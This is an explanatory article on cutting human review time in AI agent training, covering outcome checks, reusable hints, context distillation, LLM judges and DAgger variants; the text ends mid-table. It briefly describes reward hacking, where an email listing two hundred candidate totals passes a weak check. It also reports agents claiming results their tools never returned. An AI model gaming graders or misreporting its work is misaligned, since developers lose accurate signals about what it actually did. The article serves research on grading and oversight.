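# Reducing human review in AI agent training: failed runs, reusable hints and automated judges

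## What people do when an AI agent is trained, and what their time costs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as running code, opening a file or sending an email, and gets the result before choosing the next. Training an agent to do this better takes human time because someone has to read what it did, find the mistakes and say what would have been better. Developers can cut that time in three main ways. They can read only the failed attempts, write one instruction for each kind of mistake and reuse it wherever the mistake recurs, or have other language models do the reading. People disagree about how much of this time to cut, mostly because a grading model's verdict can end up replacing the human judgement it was supposed to copy.

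### One office task, step by step

*OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) has 300 tasks for agents in a simulated office with Word, Excel, a calendar, an email client and a few other applications. This example combines two of them, with made-up amounts. A spreadsheet lists an employee's base salary (80,000), stock (10,000) and bonus (5,000). Next year the base rises by 5% and the stock and bonus by 10% each. The agent has to work out the new total and email it to the manager, Rena. The right answer is 84,000 + 11,000 + 5,500 = 100,500.

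Suppose the agent does this:

1. It lists the files in the data folder and finds `salary.xlsx`.
2. It calls the tool `read_excel_file` and gets back the contents of each cell.
3. It adds the three amounts to get 95,000, multiplies by 1.05 and gets 99,750.
4. It switches to the email application and calls `send_email` with the figure 99,750.
5. It submits the task as finished.

These five steps make up one *run*, a complete attempt at a task (papers often write "trajectory", "trace" or "transcript"). The *state* at a given step is everything the agent has seen and done so far. If $o_0$ is the task description, $a_i$ the action at step $i$ and $o_i$ the result that came back, then the state before step $t$ is

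$$s_t = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

Before step 3, the state held the three amounts and three rates the agent needed, so the run went wrong at step 3.

An *outcome check* is an automatic pass-or-fail test of a run's end result. When the agent stops, OfficeBench saves the whole file system and runs a test specific to that task, which may be an exact match, a looser match, or a small program that inspects the files. For the salary task, the test would check Rena's mailbox for 100,500 and would not rely on the agent's own report of success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, makes the same distinction using a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

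The salary run fails its check, but the result doesn't show why. A person who reads the run could write a *hint*, a short instruction for acting better in a certain kind of situation: "Apply each raise to its own column before adding the columns up." The agent can then retry step 3 from the same state with the hint at the end of its prompt.

Many tasks, such as writing Rena a clear summary of the pay changes, have no stored answer that a program can compare the result against. Fixed tests can also be too rigid. Anthropic describes a grader that expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong. In such cases developers often use an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted or trained to grade another model's work. It can grade free-form answers, but it costs more than a fixed test, may grade the same answer differently the next time, and needs to be calibrated against human graders.

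### Two ways of training on the result

The most direct way to train an agent is to have it imitate good actions. Developers collect pairs of a state and a good action, then adjust the model's parameters to make the good action more probable in that state. A known weakness is that small errors compound. An agent trained only on an expert's runs will eventually make a mistake and reach a state that none of those runs contain, where it has no example to follow. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addresses this by letting the agent act, asking an expert what to do in the states the agent reaches, and adding those answers to the training data.

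Asking an expert at every such state is slow. Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Memento No More*, have the model itself play the expert, with a hint to help it. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $h$ for the hint. Training looks for new parameters $\theta'$ such that

$$\pi_{\theta'}(a \mid s) \approx \pi_\theta(a \mid s, h).$$

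*Context distillation* trains the new model to act without the hint as the old model did with it. The new model learns from the old one's full set of probabilities over possible next words, which carries more information than a single demonstrated action would.

Reinforcement learning does not need examples of good actions. The agent attempts a task many times, each run receives a score (in the simplest case, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), and training makes the actions in higher-scoring runs more likely. Nobody has to identify the step that caused a failure, but every run needs a score. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well models judge the runs of computer-using agents, puts the number of judgements in the millions. People cannot make that many, so an outcome check or an LLM judge provides the score.

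Training then reinforces whatever raises the score. If the test of Rena's mailbox only checks whether the message contains "100,500", an email listing two hundred candidate totals will pass as long as the right one is among them. Raising the score a grader gives without doing better at what the grader should measure is called *reward hacking*.

### The four human jobs

A person who reviews runs for training does up to four things: decide whether each run succeeded, find the step that went wrong, say what would have been better, and check that the correction works.

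For the salary task, a program can do the first of these, but often a program can't. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed agents that work on simulated industrial equipment. In one run, the task was to find anomalies in a chiller's water flow during a particular week. The anomaly-detection tool returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the summary reported that there were anomalies. Someone who saw only that answer would have no reason to doubt it. People also have to decide what counts as success. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail any run whose answer the agent had not obtained or verified through the environment, even if the answer was correct and would have passed a simple answer-matching test.

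Finding the step that caused the failure, or *failure attribution*, is usually more work, because the symptom tends to show up later than the cause. In the salary run, for example, the wrong figure reaches Rena at step 4, although the email tool worked correctly. That run has only five steps and is easy to read through, but the failed web-search runs in *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) average 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (word fragments). A run can also pass even though some of its steps were faulty. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) shows a run in which a team of agents answers a trivia question correctly after eight wasted search cycles and a check whose stated reasoning contradicts its conclusion.

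Then someone has to say what would have been better, in terms general enough to apply to other runs. "Send 100,500" fixes one run, while "Apply each raise to its own column" fixes every spreadsheet with the same structure, so only the second is worth training on. Liang and colleagues similarly require their annotators' repairs to change how the agent searches from the faulty step onward without giving it the answer.

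The last job is to rerun the agent with the correction and look at what it does. This takes a good share of the time, but it is easy to leave out of a budget.

### What the reading costs

Badave and colleagues report that reviewing a run took 8 to 12 minutes of human time. The reviewer read the task, checked the number of steps for signs that the agent was going in circles, and checked whether the reasoning, tool call and result were consistent at each step. The reviewer then recorded a verdict, the type of error, its location and a written reason. Badave and colleagues put the total for 225 runs at 37 to 50 person-hours, slightly more than the 30 to 45 hours that the per-run times add up to.

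That figure assumes one reader per run. Labels good enough to test other graders against take several times more work. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 human hours on the 1,019 runs in OSReward, or about 47 minutes for each run they kept. Three annotators independently read every run, including the screenshots, and wrote down their reasoning. Senior reviewers then decided the quarter of cases where the three disagreed, and the hardest cases were checked again. They estimate that training a judge takes about a hundred times as many labels.

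Other projects fall on either side of this figure. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the labelling costs of earlier collections. Who&When took 84.3 person-hours for 184 runs, or about 27 minutes each. TRAIL took about 115 person-minutes per run, with 35 minutes for the first annotator and 20 for each of four checks, which comes to $38 per run at $20 an hour. Labelling every step took annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) even longer, at 5 to 20 hours per task. *Failure as a Process* (2026) had 1,794 coding runs and more than 63,000 steps to label, and rules out manual annotation alone as too expensive. A model drafted the labels instead, and two people finalised them after reading each complete run.

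All of these figures are for building datasets, where every run needs a label. Feedback for training can take much less human time, because the developer only needs to understand each kind of mistake once. Alakuijala and colleagues estimate 19 minutes of human time per finished hint. That includes writing a *mistake filter*, a script or a prompted language model that looks for one described kind of mistake in many runs. Reading a failed run to identify the mistake takes 5 minutes, writing and revising the hint and its filter takes another 5, and checking takes the remaining 9. Half of the checking time is spent on whether the filter flags the right steps, and half on whether the hint fixes them.

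At that rate, the 24 hints for OfficeBench took 7.6 hours, and the 32 hints for ToolQA, a set of database questions, took 10.1. The conditions were favourable, since the annotators were the researchers and already knew the tasks. They also spent no time deciding whether a run had succeeded, because every training task came with a known answer. The estimate leaves out time spent waiting for models to run and writing prompts before the first round of training.

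### How to compare a reviewer with a person

To find out whether a model can take over any of this, researchers compare its answers with a person's. Badave and colleagues had an LLM judge and a human reviewer each decide whether a run contained a hallucination, meaning a claim or action that the evidence, the task or the agent's role did not support. For 224 runs the counts were:

| | Human found one | Human found none |
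|---|---|---|
| Judge found one | 141 | 36 |
| Judge found none | 12 | 35 |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers.

- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are right: 141 of the 177 runs the judge flagged, or 79.7%.
- Recall is the share of runs with a hallucination that the judge flagged: 141 of 153, or 92.2%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean runs that the judge flagged anyway: 36 of 71, or 50.7%.
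- The false negative rate is the share of runs with a hallucination that the judge missed: 12 of 153, or 7.8%. It is always 100% minus recall.
- Raw agreement is the share of all runs on which the two gave the same answer: 176 of 224, or 78.6%.

This judge had a precision of 80% even though it flagged half of the clean runs. About two thirds of all the runs contained a hallucination, so even flagging runs carelessly would usually be right. A judge that flagged every run without reading any would score 68.3% on precision, 100% on recall and 68.3% on agreement.

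Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of flagging:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.786 - 0.606}{1 - 0.606} \approx 0.456.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The judge that flags everything would score 0, which is why Huang and colleagues report kappa beside raw agreement. Even the kappa of 0.456 may be slightly too high, because the reviewers' files also contained the judge's answer, with an instruction to ignore it at first.

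"False positive" is easy to misread in these numbers because its meaning depends on what the grader is checking for. If the grader is checking whether a run contains an error, a false positive is an error reported where there is none. If it is checking whether a run succeeded, a false positive is a failed run graded as a success, which is often the more harmful mistake in training.

The measures also treat the human answer as correct, but people disagree with each other. They mostly agree on whether a run fully succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. The three annotators for OSReward were unanimous on 75% of runs. People agree less on which steps were errors. Three annotators inspected each step for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) and had to give evidence for every error they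 marked, yet their Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.538. The comparison is rough because the projects used different runs and rules. Still, human labels are a much less reliable standard for testing whether a model can find the faulty step than for testing whether it can judge a run's success.

### Three savings and three views

Alakuijala and colleagues list three measures that reduced their own human effort. In *failure-only review*, an outcome check determines whether each run passed, so people never read the runs that passed and usually read only some of those that failed. Reusing hints means that a person writes one hint for each kind of mistake, however many runs contain it. Automated reviewers search for the faulty step in place of people. In *Memento No More* they look only for mistakes that a person has already described, but a more capable model could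 in principle also find new kinds of mistake, write the hints and check the results.

The three views differ on how far to go in that direction. On the first view, people should keep writing the hints, and software should find where they apply. On the second, language models are now good enough to grade the runs and write the hints. Those who hold the third view want people to keep reading runs, including some that passed, and prefer a fixed check to a model's opinion wherever someone can write one.

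## The case for human-written hints applied by software

An agent that adds up salary columns before applying the raises will repeat the mistake in other spreadsheets with that layout, so a person who has read one of these runs learns almost nothing from reading fifty more. On the first view, review needs a human only once per kind of mistake, to recognize it and know what the agent should do instead. Software can find the other cases, correct the agent in each of them and train it on the corrections.

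This view assumes that checking a run for a known mistake is much easier than working out what went wrong. Working out what went wrong takes some idea of what a good run looks like, whereas a fairly weak model can often answer a yes-or-no question such as "Does this step list institutions without removing duplicates?" Alakuijala and colleagues draw a similar contrast with earlier systems in which agents wrote critiques of their own runs. Those critiques look much like hints, but an agent can only criticise mistakes it is able to spot, and language models are known to be weak at spotting their own. A description written by a person avoids that limit.

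*Memento No More* is the fullest test of this view. Its agent, which runs on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, learns to do simulated office work from OfficeBench and answer database questions from ToolQA.

### One mistake from start to finish

The ToolQA questions fall into six groups, including flights, Airbnb listings and DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent has nine tools for looking things up. At each step it writes a few sentences of reasoning and some Python code, and the code's output becomes its next observation. It finishes by submitting a report and an answer.

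The first round of training uses *initial hints*. The researchers start the agent with little more than its tool documentation, watch what it does, and add guidance where it struggles: an example tool call, a strategy for a certain type of task, or advice on what to think about before acting. The agent then works through the training tasks with these hints in its prompt, and context distillation trains it to behave the same way without them. After that round, the researchers can remove the tool documentation from the prompt too.

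The agent still makes mistakes that nobody thought to warn it about. One DBLP question asks which institutions took part in a study called "2D-FRFT Encryption". The agent loads the citation graph, looks up the paper and gets a record for each author, with the author's institution in a field named `org`. It copies these fields into a list, joins them up and submits the result. If two authors work at the same university, the answer names that university twice. From the second round on, the researchers deal with mistakes of this sort as follows:

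1. The agent attempts every training task three times, with no hints in its prompt.
2. The outcome check compares each answer with the stored one and sets the failures aside.
3. A person reads some of the failed runs and notices the repeated institution.
4. The person describes the mistake and builds a mistake filter for it. The filter can be a script that matches strings or inspects the structure of the agent's code. Here it might look for `org` fields that go into a list and never into a set, which is Python's structure for collections without duplicates. Where a mistake leaves no such fixed trace, a language model reads the steps with the description in its prompt.
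5. The filter searches the collected runs and returns the states in which the agent made this mistake, whatever paper the question was about.
6. At each of those states, software adds the same hint to the end of the agent's prompt: "Remember to remove duplicate institutions."
7. The agent chooses its action again from the same state. This time it reasons that a set will prevent duplicate entries, and writes `orgs = set()` where it had written `orgs = []`.
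8. Training adjusts the model so that it acts this way without the hint.

Some mistakes occur in only a few states, so the researchers sample several corrected actions from each state and balance the training data so that common mistakes do not dominate it.

The agent's own model from the previous round of training did the reviewing in step 4 and produced the corrections in step 7. No stronger model took part after the person had written the description and the hint. This is good evidence for the first view, because it means the agent could already recognise the mistake and already knew how to avoid it, and only lacked the reminder. Without a stronger model, though, if the agent gets a step wrong even with the hint, there is no better behaviour to train on, and the person has to find another hint or give up on that mistake.

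A filter's errors should do less harm than those of a grader whose verdict is used as the reward, because the filter only determines where a hint goes. If it flags a step where the agent had already removed the duplicates, the "corrected" action will be much like the original. If it misses a case, the training set has one fewer example. Errors do more harm when the hint would be bad advice in the wrong place, such as a hint to stop searching.

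### How the hint gets into the model's weights

In context distillation, the model with the hint is the *teacher*, and the *student* starts as a copy without it. Both read the same corrected action one token at a time, and training narrows the gap between their probabilities for each next token. The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over tokens $x$ is

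$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to tokens that $P$ favours. With $\theta$ for the teacher's parameters, $\theta'$ for the student's, and $a_{<k}$ for the part of the action before its $k$-th token, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') = \sum_{(s,a,h) \in D} \sum_k \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, h, a_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s, a_{<k})\big).$$

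The data set $D$ holds the triples of state, corrected action and hint from steps 5 to 7. Training changes only the student's parameters, using a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the existing ones.

In an example with made-up numbers, the agent is at the token where it decides how to store the institutions. The teacher, which has read the hint, gives a set 90% probability and a list 10%, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.8) \approx 1.15$. If training moves the student to 85% and 15%, the divergence falls to about 0.01. At most other tokens in the action, the hint makes no difference, so the teacher and student already agree and the loss is close to zero without anyone having to mark which tokens matter.

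The order of the two distributions matters as well. The formula above averages over the teacher's choices, so it penalizes the student heavily for ruling out something the teacher would probably do. Some other self-distillation methods reverse the order and average over the student's choices. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad show in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that the reversed form can make worse actions more likely even when the teacher is better than the student. They prove that the forward form steadily improves the student, provided the student trains on states it currently visits. *Memento No More* uses the forward form, but its states come from the current student only at the start of each round.

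Training a model to do without its prompt could also teach it to ignore prompts. To guard against this, in the first round Alakuijala and colleagues hide each part of the initial hints from the student with a probability of 90%, so the student still sometimes sees instructions and has to follow them.

*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) gives a reason to put the hint at the faulty step instead of showing the agent a full correct solution at the start. A full solution is informative, but it shows the teacher a sequence of future actions unconnected to the student's situation at that step. An error message is tied to the right step, but it often doesn't show which earlier decision caused the error. The best context for a correction explains the failure and addresses only the decision that needs to change. A hint about duplicates at the step that builds the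 list does both.

Agents may refer to an inserted hint in their later output. In *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training software-engineering agents, the agents tended to recite the hint or use it to justify later actions, and some quoted test names from it. Those remarks refer to nothing once the hint is removed from the training data. *SPROUT* therefore replaces the hint with a short step written in the agent's own voice, which stays in the data as if the agent had thought of it. *Memento No More* is less exposed to this problem because it trains only on the corrected action, not on everything that follows, and because a general rule about duplicates contains no test names to leak. But the reasoning that comes with a corrected action could still mention a hint that the student can't see.

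### Results after each round

The agent's accuracy on test tasks rose in both corrective rounds:

| After round | New corrective hints, ToolQA | Correct, ToolQA | New corrective hints, OfficeBench | Correct, OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 91.8% | none | 82.8% |
| 2 | 14 | 95.7% | 12 | 87.3% |
| 3 | 18 | 97.9% | 12 | 90.3% |

On ToolQA, each corrective round removed about half of the remaining errors, cutting wrong answers from 8.2% to 4.3% and then 2.1%. On OfficeBench, each round removed about a quarter. After the third round, the ToolQA agent made fewer errors than dedicated agents that kept the hints for the right group of tasks in their prompts. It also did better than an agent with the hints for all six groups in its prompt, which a developer would normally have to use when it is hard to predict which hint a step will need. The trained agent also outperformed GPT-4o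 and DeepSeek-V3, which were much stronger general models at the time, though newer models have since overtaken both.

The differences between rounds are small. About 320 of the 1,076 ToolQA questions (30%) are test questions, so the increase from 95.7% to 97.9% is about seven questions. The questions come from 100 templates, and every template appears in both the training and test sets. The results therefore apply to new questions of familiar kinds and don't show whether the hints help on unfamiliar ones.

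### What the hours add up to

In *Memento No More*, the 32 corrective hints for ToolQA took about ten hours of human time. About 650 of the ToolQA questions are for training, and with three attempts at each, two corrective rounds produce about 3,900 runs. At 10 minutes per run, the middle of the range that Badave and colleagues measured, reading them all would take about 650 hours, more than sixty times as long as the hints took.

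This overstates the benefit of hints, because most of the saving comes from the outcome check. If the agent failed on training questions as often as on test questions, about 160 runs failed before the first set of corrective hints and about 80 before the second. A person could have read all 240 failures in 40 hours. Skipping the runs that passed therefore cuts the time from 650 hours to 40, and describing each kind of mistake once cuts it from 40 to 10. The second step saves more work than the 30-hour difference, because the 40 hours of reading would only locate the mistakes, while the 10 hours include less than three hours of reading and also cover writing the hints and testing that they work.

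Each percentage point gained also takes more human time in later rounds. On ToolQA, it took 68 minutes in the second round and 155 in the third. On OfficeBench, the time rose from 51 minutes to 76. This would make sense if people notice the most frequent mistakes first. Past some point, each remaining kind of mistake will be so rare that writing a hint for it saves hardly any time over fixing the one run.

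The ten hours exclude the time spent writing the initial hints, which may have taken longer. Those hints had already brought the ToolQA agent to 91.8% before the corrective rounds began. The researchers' familiarity with the tasks also helped. Someone who knows that a database lists an institution once per author will spot the duplicates immediately, while a reviewer new to the data might think the agent's answer is correct and the stored one is wrong. For a medical or legal agent, an expert would have to look for the mistake, and the five minutes allowed may not be enough.

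The known answers save time too. Without them, somebody has to judge which runs failed before anyone can study the failures, and this takes longer as the agent improves. At 95.7% accuracy, only about one run in 23 fails, so a person reading randomly chosen runs at 10 minutes each would need almost four hours on average to find one failure. Finding 18 mistakes for the third round would take about 70 hours, even if every failure revealed a new kind of mistake. A filter for a mistake that somebody has already described works without the answers, but finding that mistake in the first place takes either the answers or a lot of reading.

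### From DAgger to experts who answer only when needed

The reason for training on the agent's own mistakes goes back to DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, first circulated and then presented at a conference in 2011. Suppose an agent has learned from an expert's runs, and in the states that the expert visits it picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. If every error cost only one step, a run of $T$ steps would contain $T\varepsilon$ errors on average. But errors compound, and one at step $t$ can spoil all the remaining $T - t$ steps. Adding $\varepsilon(T-t)$ over all steps gives a total that grows with the square of the length of the run. With $J$ for the expected total cost of a run, $\pi$ for the agent and $\pi^*$ for the expert, the bound is

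$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

For a run of 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, $T\varepsilon$ is half an error, while $T^2\varepsilon$ is 25 errors. Real agents usually do better than the worst case, but on some problems the number of extra errors does grow in proportion to $T^2$.

With DAgger, after enough rounds of acting, expert labelling and retraining, the bound becomes roughly

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

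where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the agent itself visits. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within three steps, then $u$ is about 3 and the 50-step run has an expected extra cost of 1.5. The price of this improvement is the expert's time, because the expert labels every state.

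Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that human drivers also tire and give poor labels this way, because people steer badly when they can't feel the effect of their own steering. Their variant, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict whether the agent's steering is about to differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. When it is, the expert takes over, and only those states are added to the training data. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer labels than DAgger, and the resulting agent crashed less. The expert was a rule-based program, so the experiment measured the number of queries rather than human hours.

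Other variants differ mainly in who decides when the expert steps in. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), the human decides and so has to watch all the time. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help when the state is unfamiliar or risky. *ThriftyDAgger* measures unfamiliarity by how much several copies of the agent, trained on different samples of the data, disagree. It treats a state as risky when a learned estimate of the chance of finishing the task is low. The user sets a budget for help, such as 1% of time steps, which determines both thresholds.

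Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated robot arm that picks up a ring and places it over a peg. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 24 for SafeDAgger and 24 for plain imitation. During training, it interrupted the human 0.88 times per attempt, against 3.89 for SafeDAgger. But each interruption lasted much longer, so the human performed 43.6 actions per attempt, more than twice SafeDAgger's 19.8. Hoque and colleagues calculate the burden on the human as the number of interruptions multiplied by the sum of the switching time and the actions per interruption. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger when a switch takes more than about eight time steps.

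Interruptions reduced how much people and robots got done in the ThriftyDAgger user study, where ten people each looked after three simulated robots and played a card-matching game in between. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 with the next best method, and the players found 58% more pairs of cards.

The version of ThriftyDAgger that asked for help only in unfamiliar states succeeded in 49 attempts instead of 73. The ring may get stuck at the edge of the peg in a position the robot has seen many times, so checking for unfamiliar states would not catch the problem. The duplicated institutions are a similar mistake, because the agent is writing ordinary code in a familiar situation and has no particular reason to be unsure. A system that asked for help when the agent was uncertain would probably miss the mistake, but a filter based on a person's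 description can find it however confident the agent was.

An agent that asks for help when it is uncertain can also ask too often. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found that a fixed uncertainty threshold kept triggering requests for expert help in situations the agent had already mastered, and replaced it with a learned rule that adapts as the agent improves. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) instead bases the decision to ask on general-purpose models that estimate a robot's progress on its task. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, the results of asking for help in novel or risky states depend on how accurately novelty and risk are estimated.

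*Memento No More* avoids much of this difficulty because its agent works in software. A robot has to ask for help before it drops the ring, when it can only guess how the attempt will end. A stored run of a software agent already has its result, and the developer can return to any state in it days later and try a different action. A person can therefore review failures in any order and at any time, without keeping an agent waiting. Hints also spare people from giving the same help repeatedly. In all of the robot variants, a human who has shown the robot how to free a stuck ring may have to show it again the next time.

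### The same training in Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5, a commercial coding model that the code-editor company Cursor released in May 2026, uses a very similar form of training. It starts from an open model, Kimi K2.5, and learns mainly through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains why a score at the end of a run is not enough. Runs can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets the error "Tool not found", carries on and may well finish the task. One bad call among hundreds barely affects the final score, so training on that score does little to discourage it.

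Cursor inserts a short hint at the turn with the bad call, in this case a reminder that lists the available tools. With the hint, the model gives less probability to the missing tool and more to a valid one. A KL loss then moves the model without the hint towards those probabilities, for that turn only, while reinforcement learning continues on the whole run. Cursor applied this to a range of behaviours, including coding style and how the model communicates with users.

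This goes beyond *Memento No More* by addressing mistakes in runs that may have passed, such as the bad tool call, a confusing explanation or an ugly piece of code. A person who read only failures would be unlikely to see them. Cursor reports benchmark results for the finished model but not for the hints separately, so the release shows that the company found the technique worth using at scale, but not how much it contributed. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) puts the computing time for self-distillation at two to four times that of ordinary training on fixed examples.

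In its announcement, Cursor writes only that "we construct a short hint", which could mean that an engineer, a script or another model writes it. A script could write the hint for the missing tool, since the error message identifies the faulty turn and the system already has the list of tools. Somebody had to decide once that such errors deserved a reminder, but no one has to review individual cases after that. A confusing explanation, however, produces no error message, so a person or a language model has to notice that it is confusing and work out what a clearer one would have needed.

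Several research groups have since had a model write the hints. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026), the agent's current model finds the faulty step and writes the hint itself. It relies on a reference solution for mathematics problems, the official explanation for programming contests, and test results and error messages for software tasks. Much of the human insight still comes from solutions that people wrote for other purposes.

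In *AHEAD* (2026), a separate language model reads failed runs, picks out the faulty steps and writes the corrections. The paper reports better results than reinforcement learning alone on three benchmarks, all with fairly short runs and clear outcomes. It also warns that the model may not find the right step when errors are subtle, build up gradually, or involve leaving something out. Forgetting to remove duplicates is one such omission. Every line of code in that run works as intended, so a reviewer has to notice that a line is missing.

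## The case for letting language models grade runs and write hints

In *Memento No More*, a person still reads failed runs, works out what went wrong and writes the hint. The second view is that a language model can do all of this, and can also decide which runs failed when there is no stored answer to compare them with.

One argument for using language models is that human labels are slow, costly and inconsistent. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that these limits matter most when grading has to run continuously during training. A language model can read every failed run instead of a sample, and it gets the same instructions every time.

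The rest of the argument is that models keep improving, while people read no faster than before. A developer who uses a model to write hints can replace it with a better one. In *JEF-Hinter*, Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025) replaced GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 as the hint writer. Agents that used the new hints did about 5% better on a set of office-software tasks and about 2% better on a set of tasks on simple web pages.

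### From chat answers to agent runs

The use of language models to correct and grade answers predates today's agents. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to make a chatbot less harmful without paying people to label harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles, had the model criticise and rewrite its own answers to fit them, and trained it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that fitted the principles better, and its choices supplied the reward. People still wrote the principles and labelled which answers were helpful.

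In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human voters on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two answers was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result gave LLM judges credibility, but they have known biases. In an earlier version of their survey, You and colleagues mention a preference for long answers and for answers that resemble the judge's own.

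A chat answer usually gives a grader most of what it needs in a few paragraphs, but an agent's run is longer, and much of what matters happens outside the text. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024), Pan and colleagues had models grade such runs, using agents' actions and screenshots to judge whether they had succeeded at tasks on websites and phones. They used the verdicts to decide when an agent should try again and which runs it should learn from.

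### Hints from a model, then training without them

Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2025), in *Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*, give the hint writer's job to GPT-4o. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up relevant text and adding it to a model's prompt. Their agents run on Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, in versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They do household chores in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation, and buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The method has four stages:

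1. The agent attempts 1,200 training tasks in each environment, and the environment reports which runs succeeded.
2. GPT-4o reads each failed run and writes one to four hints of at most 120 characters. It has to use placeholders instead of names, as in "Ensure the {container} is open before attempting to place the {object} inside." Software then removes near-duplicates.
3. The agent works through training tasks again. For each one, a small model picks three hints written for the same type of task and puts them in the prompt at the start.
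4. The researchers keep the successful runs, delete the hints from them and train the agent on what remains.

The last stage has the same aim as context distillation, but it trains the student on the text of the run instead of the teacher's probabilities for each token. The WebShop scores below are out of 100 and measure how well the purchase matched the request.

| | ALFWorld success, 14B | WebShop score, 14B | ALFWorld success, 7B | WebShop score, 7B |
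|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no hints | 79.9% | 60.9 | 26.5% | 28.1 |
| No training, hints in the prompt | 82.1% | 67.1 | 71.3% | 18.5 |
| Trained on successes achieved without hints | 85.5% | 72.1 | 62.7% | 54.4 |
| Trained on successes achieved with hints | 91.0% | 72.4 | 73.9% | 61.0 |

Comparing the last two rows shows what the hints contributed, since an agent can learn a good deal from its own successes without them. For the larger model, the hints added 5.6 points on household tasks, or seven to eight of the 134 test tasks, and almost nothing on shopping. The smaller model gained 11 points on household tasks and 7 on shopping. All the results come from a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

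Hints in the prompt made the smaller model worse at shopping. Ibrahim and colleagues think the hints pushed it towards the wrong product attributes or narrowed its searches too much. Yet training on runs made with the same hints gave the best score in the column, probably because the researchers discarded shopping runs that scored below 67. A misleading hint tends to lead to a bad purchase, so this filter would have removed many of the runs that such hints had spoiled.

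People no longer have to find the mistake or say what would have been better, and nobody checks the individual hints. But the designers of the two environments had already defined success for every task, and the researchers chose the task types, the number of hints per task and the cut-off of 67. The method also uses many more hints than the human-written approach. In the failures-to-hints stage, GPT-4o wrote 760 hints for one of the household agents, covering six types of task, whereas people wrote 32 corrective hints for all of ToolQA. Few developers would read through 760 hints to find the wrong ones.

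### Zooming in on the decisive steps

Runs on websites can be too long even for a model to read well. A single page may be more than 10,000 tokens long, and a run may have more than twenty steps. JEF-Hinter (Just-in-time Episodic Feedback Hinter) first has a model pick out the one or two steps that mattered most, such as a choice that settled the outcome or an avoidable mistake. The hint writer then gets the agent's reasoning, actions and rewards for the whole run, but page contents only around those steps. This cuts the text by 80% to 95%. The hint writer produces a one-line hint, which the system stores with a description of the situation it applies to. When the agent starts a new task, another model looks up the hints that fit the task's goal.

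The method keeps hints in the prompt instead of training the agent, so it works with closed models whose parameters a developer can't change, and anyone can trace a hint back to the run it came from.

Nekoei and colleagues tested it on MiniWoB++, a set of small single-page tasks, and WorkArena-L1, which has agents fill in forms and sort lists in the business software ServiceNow. With GPT-5 as both the agent and the hint writer, the average success rates were:

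| | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena-L1 |
|---|---|---|
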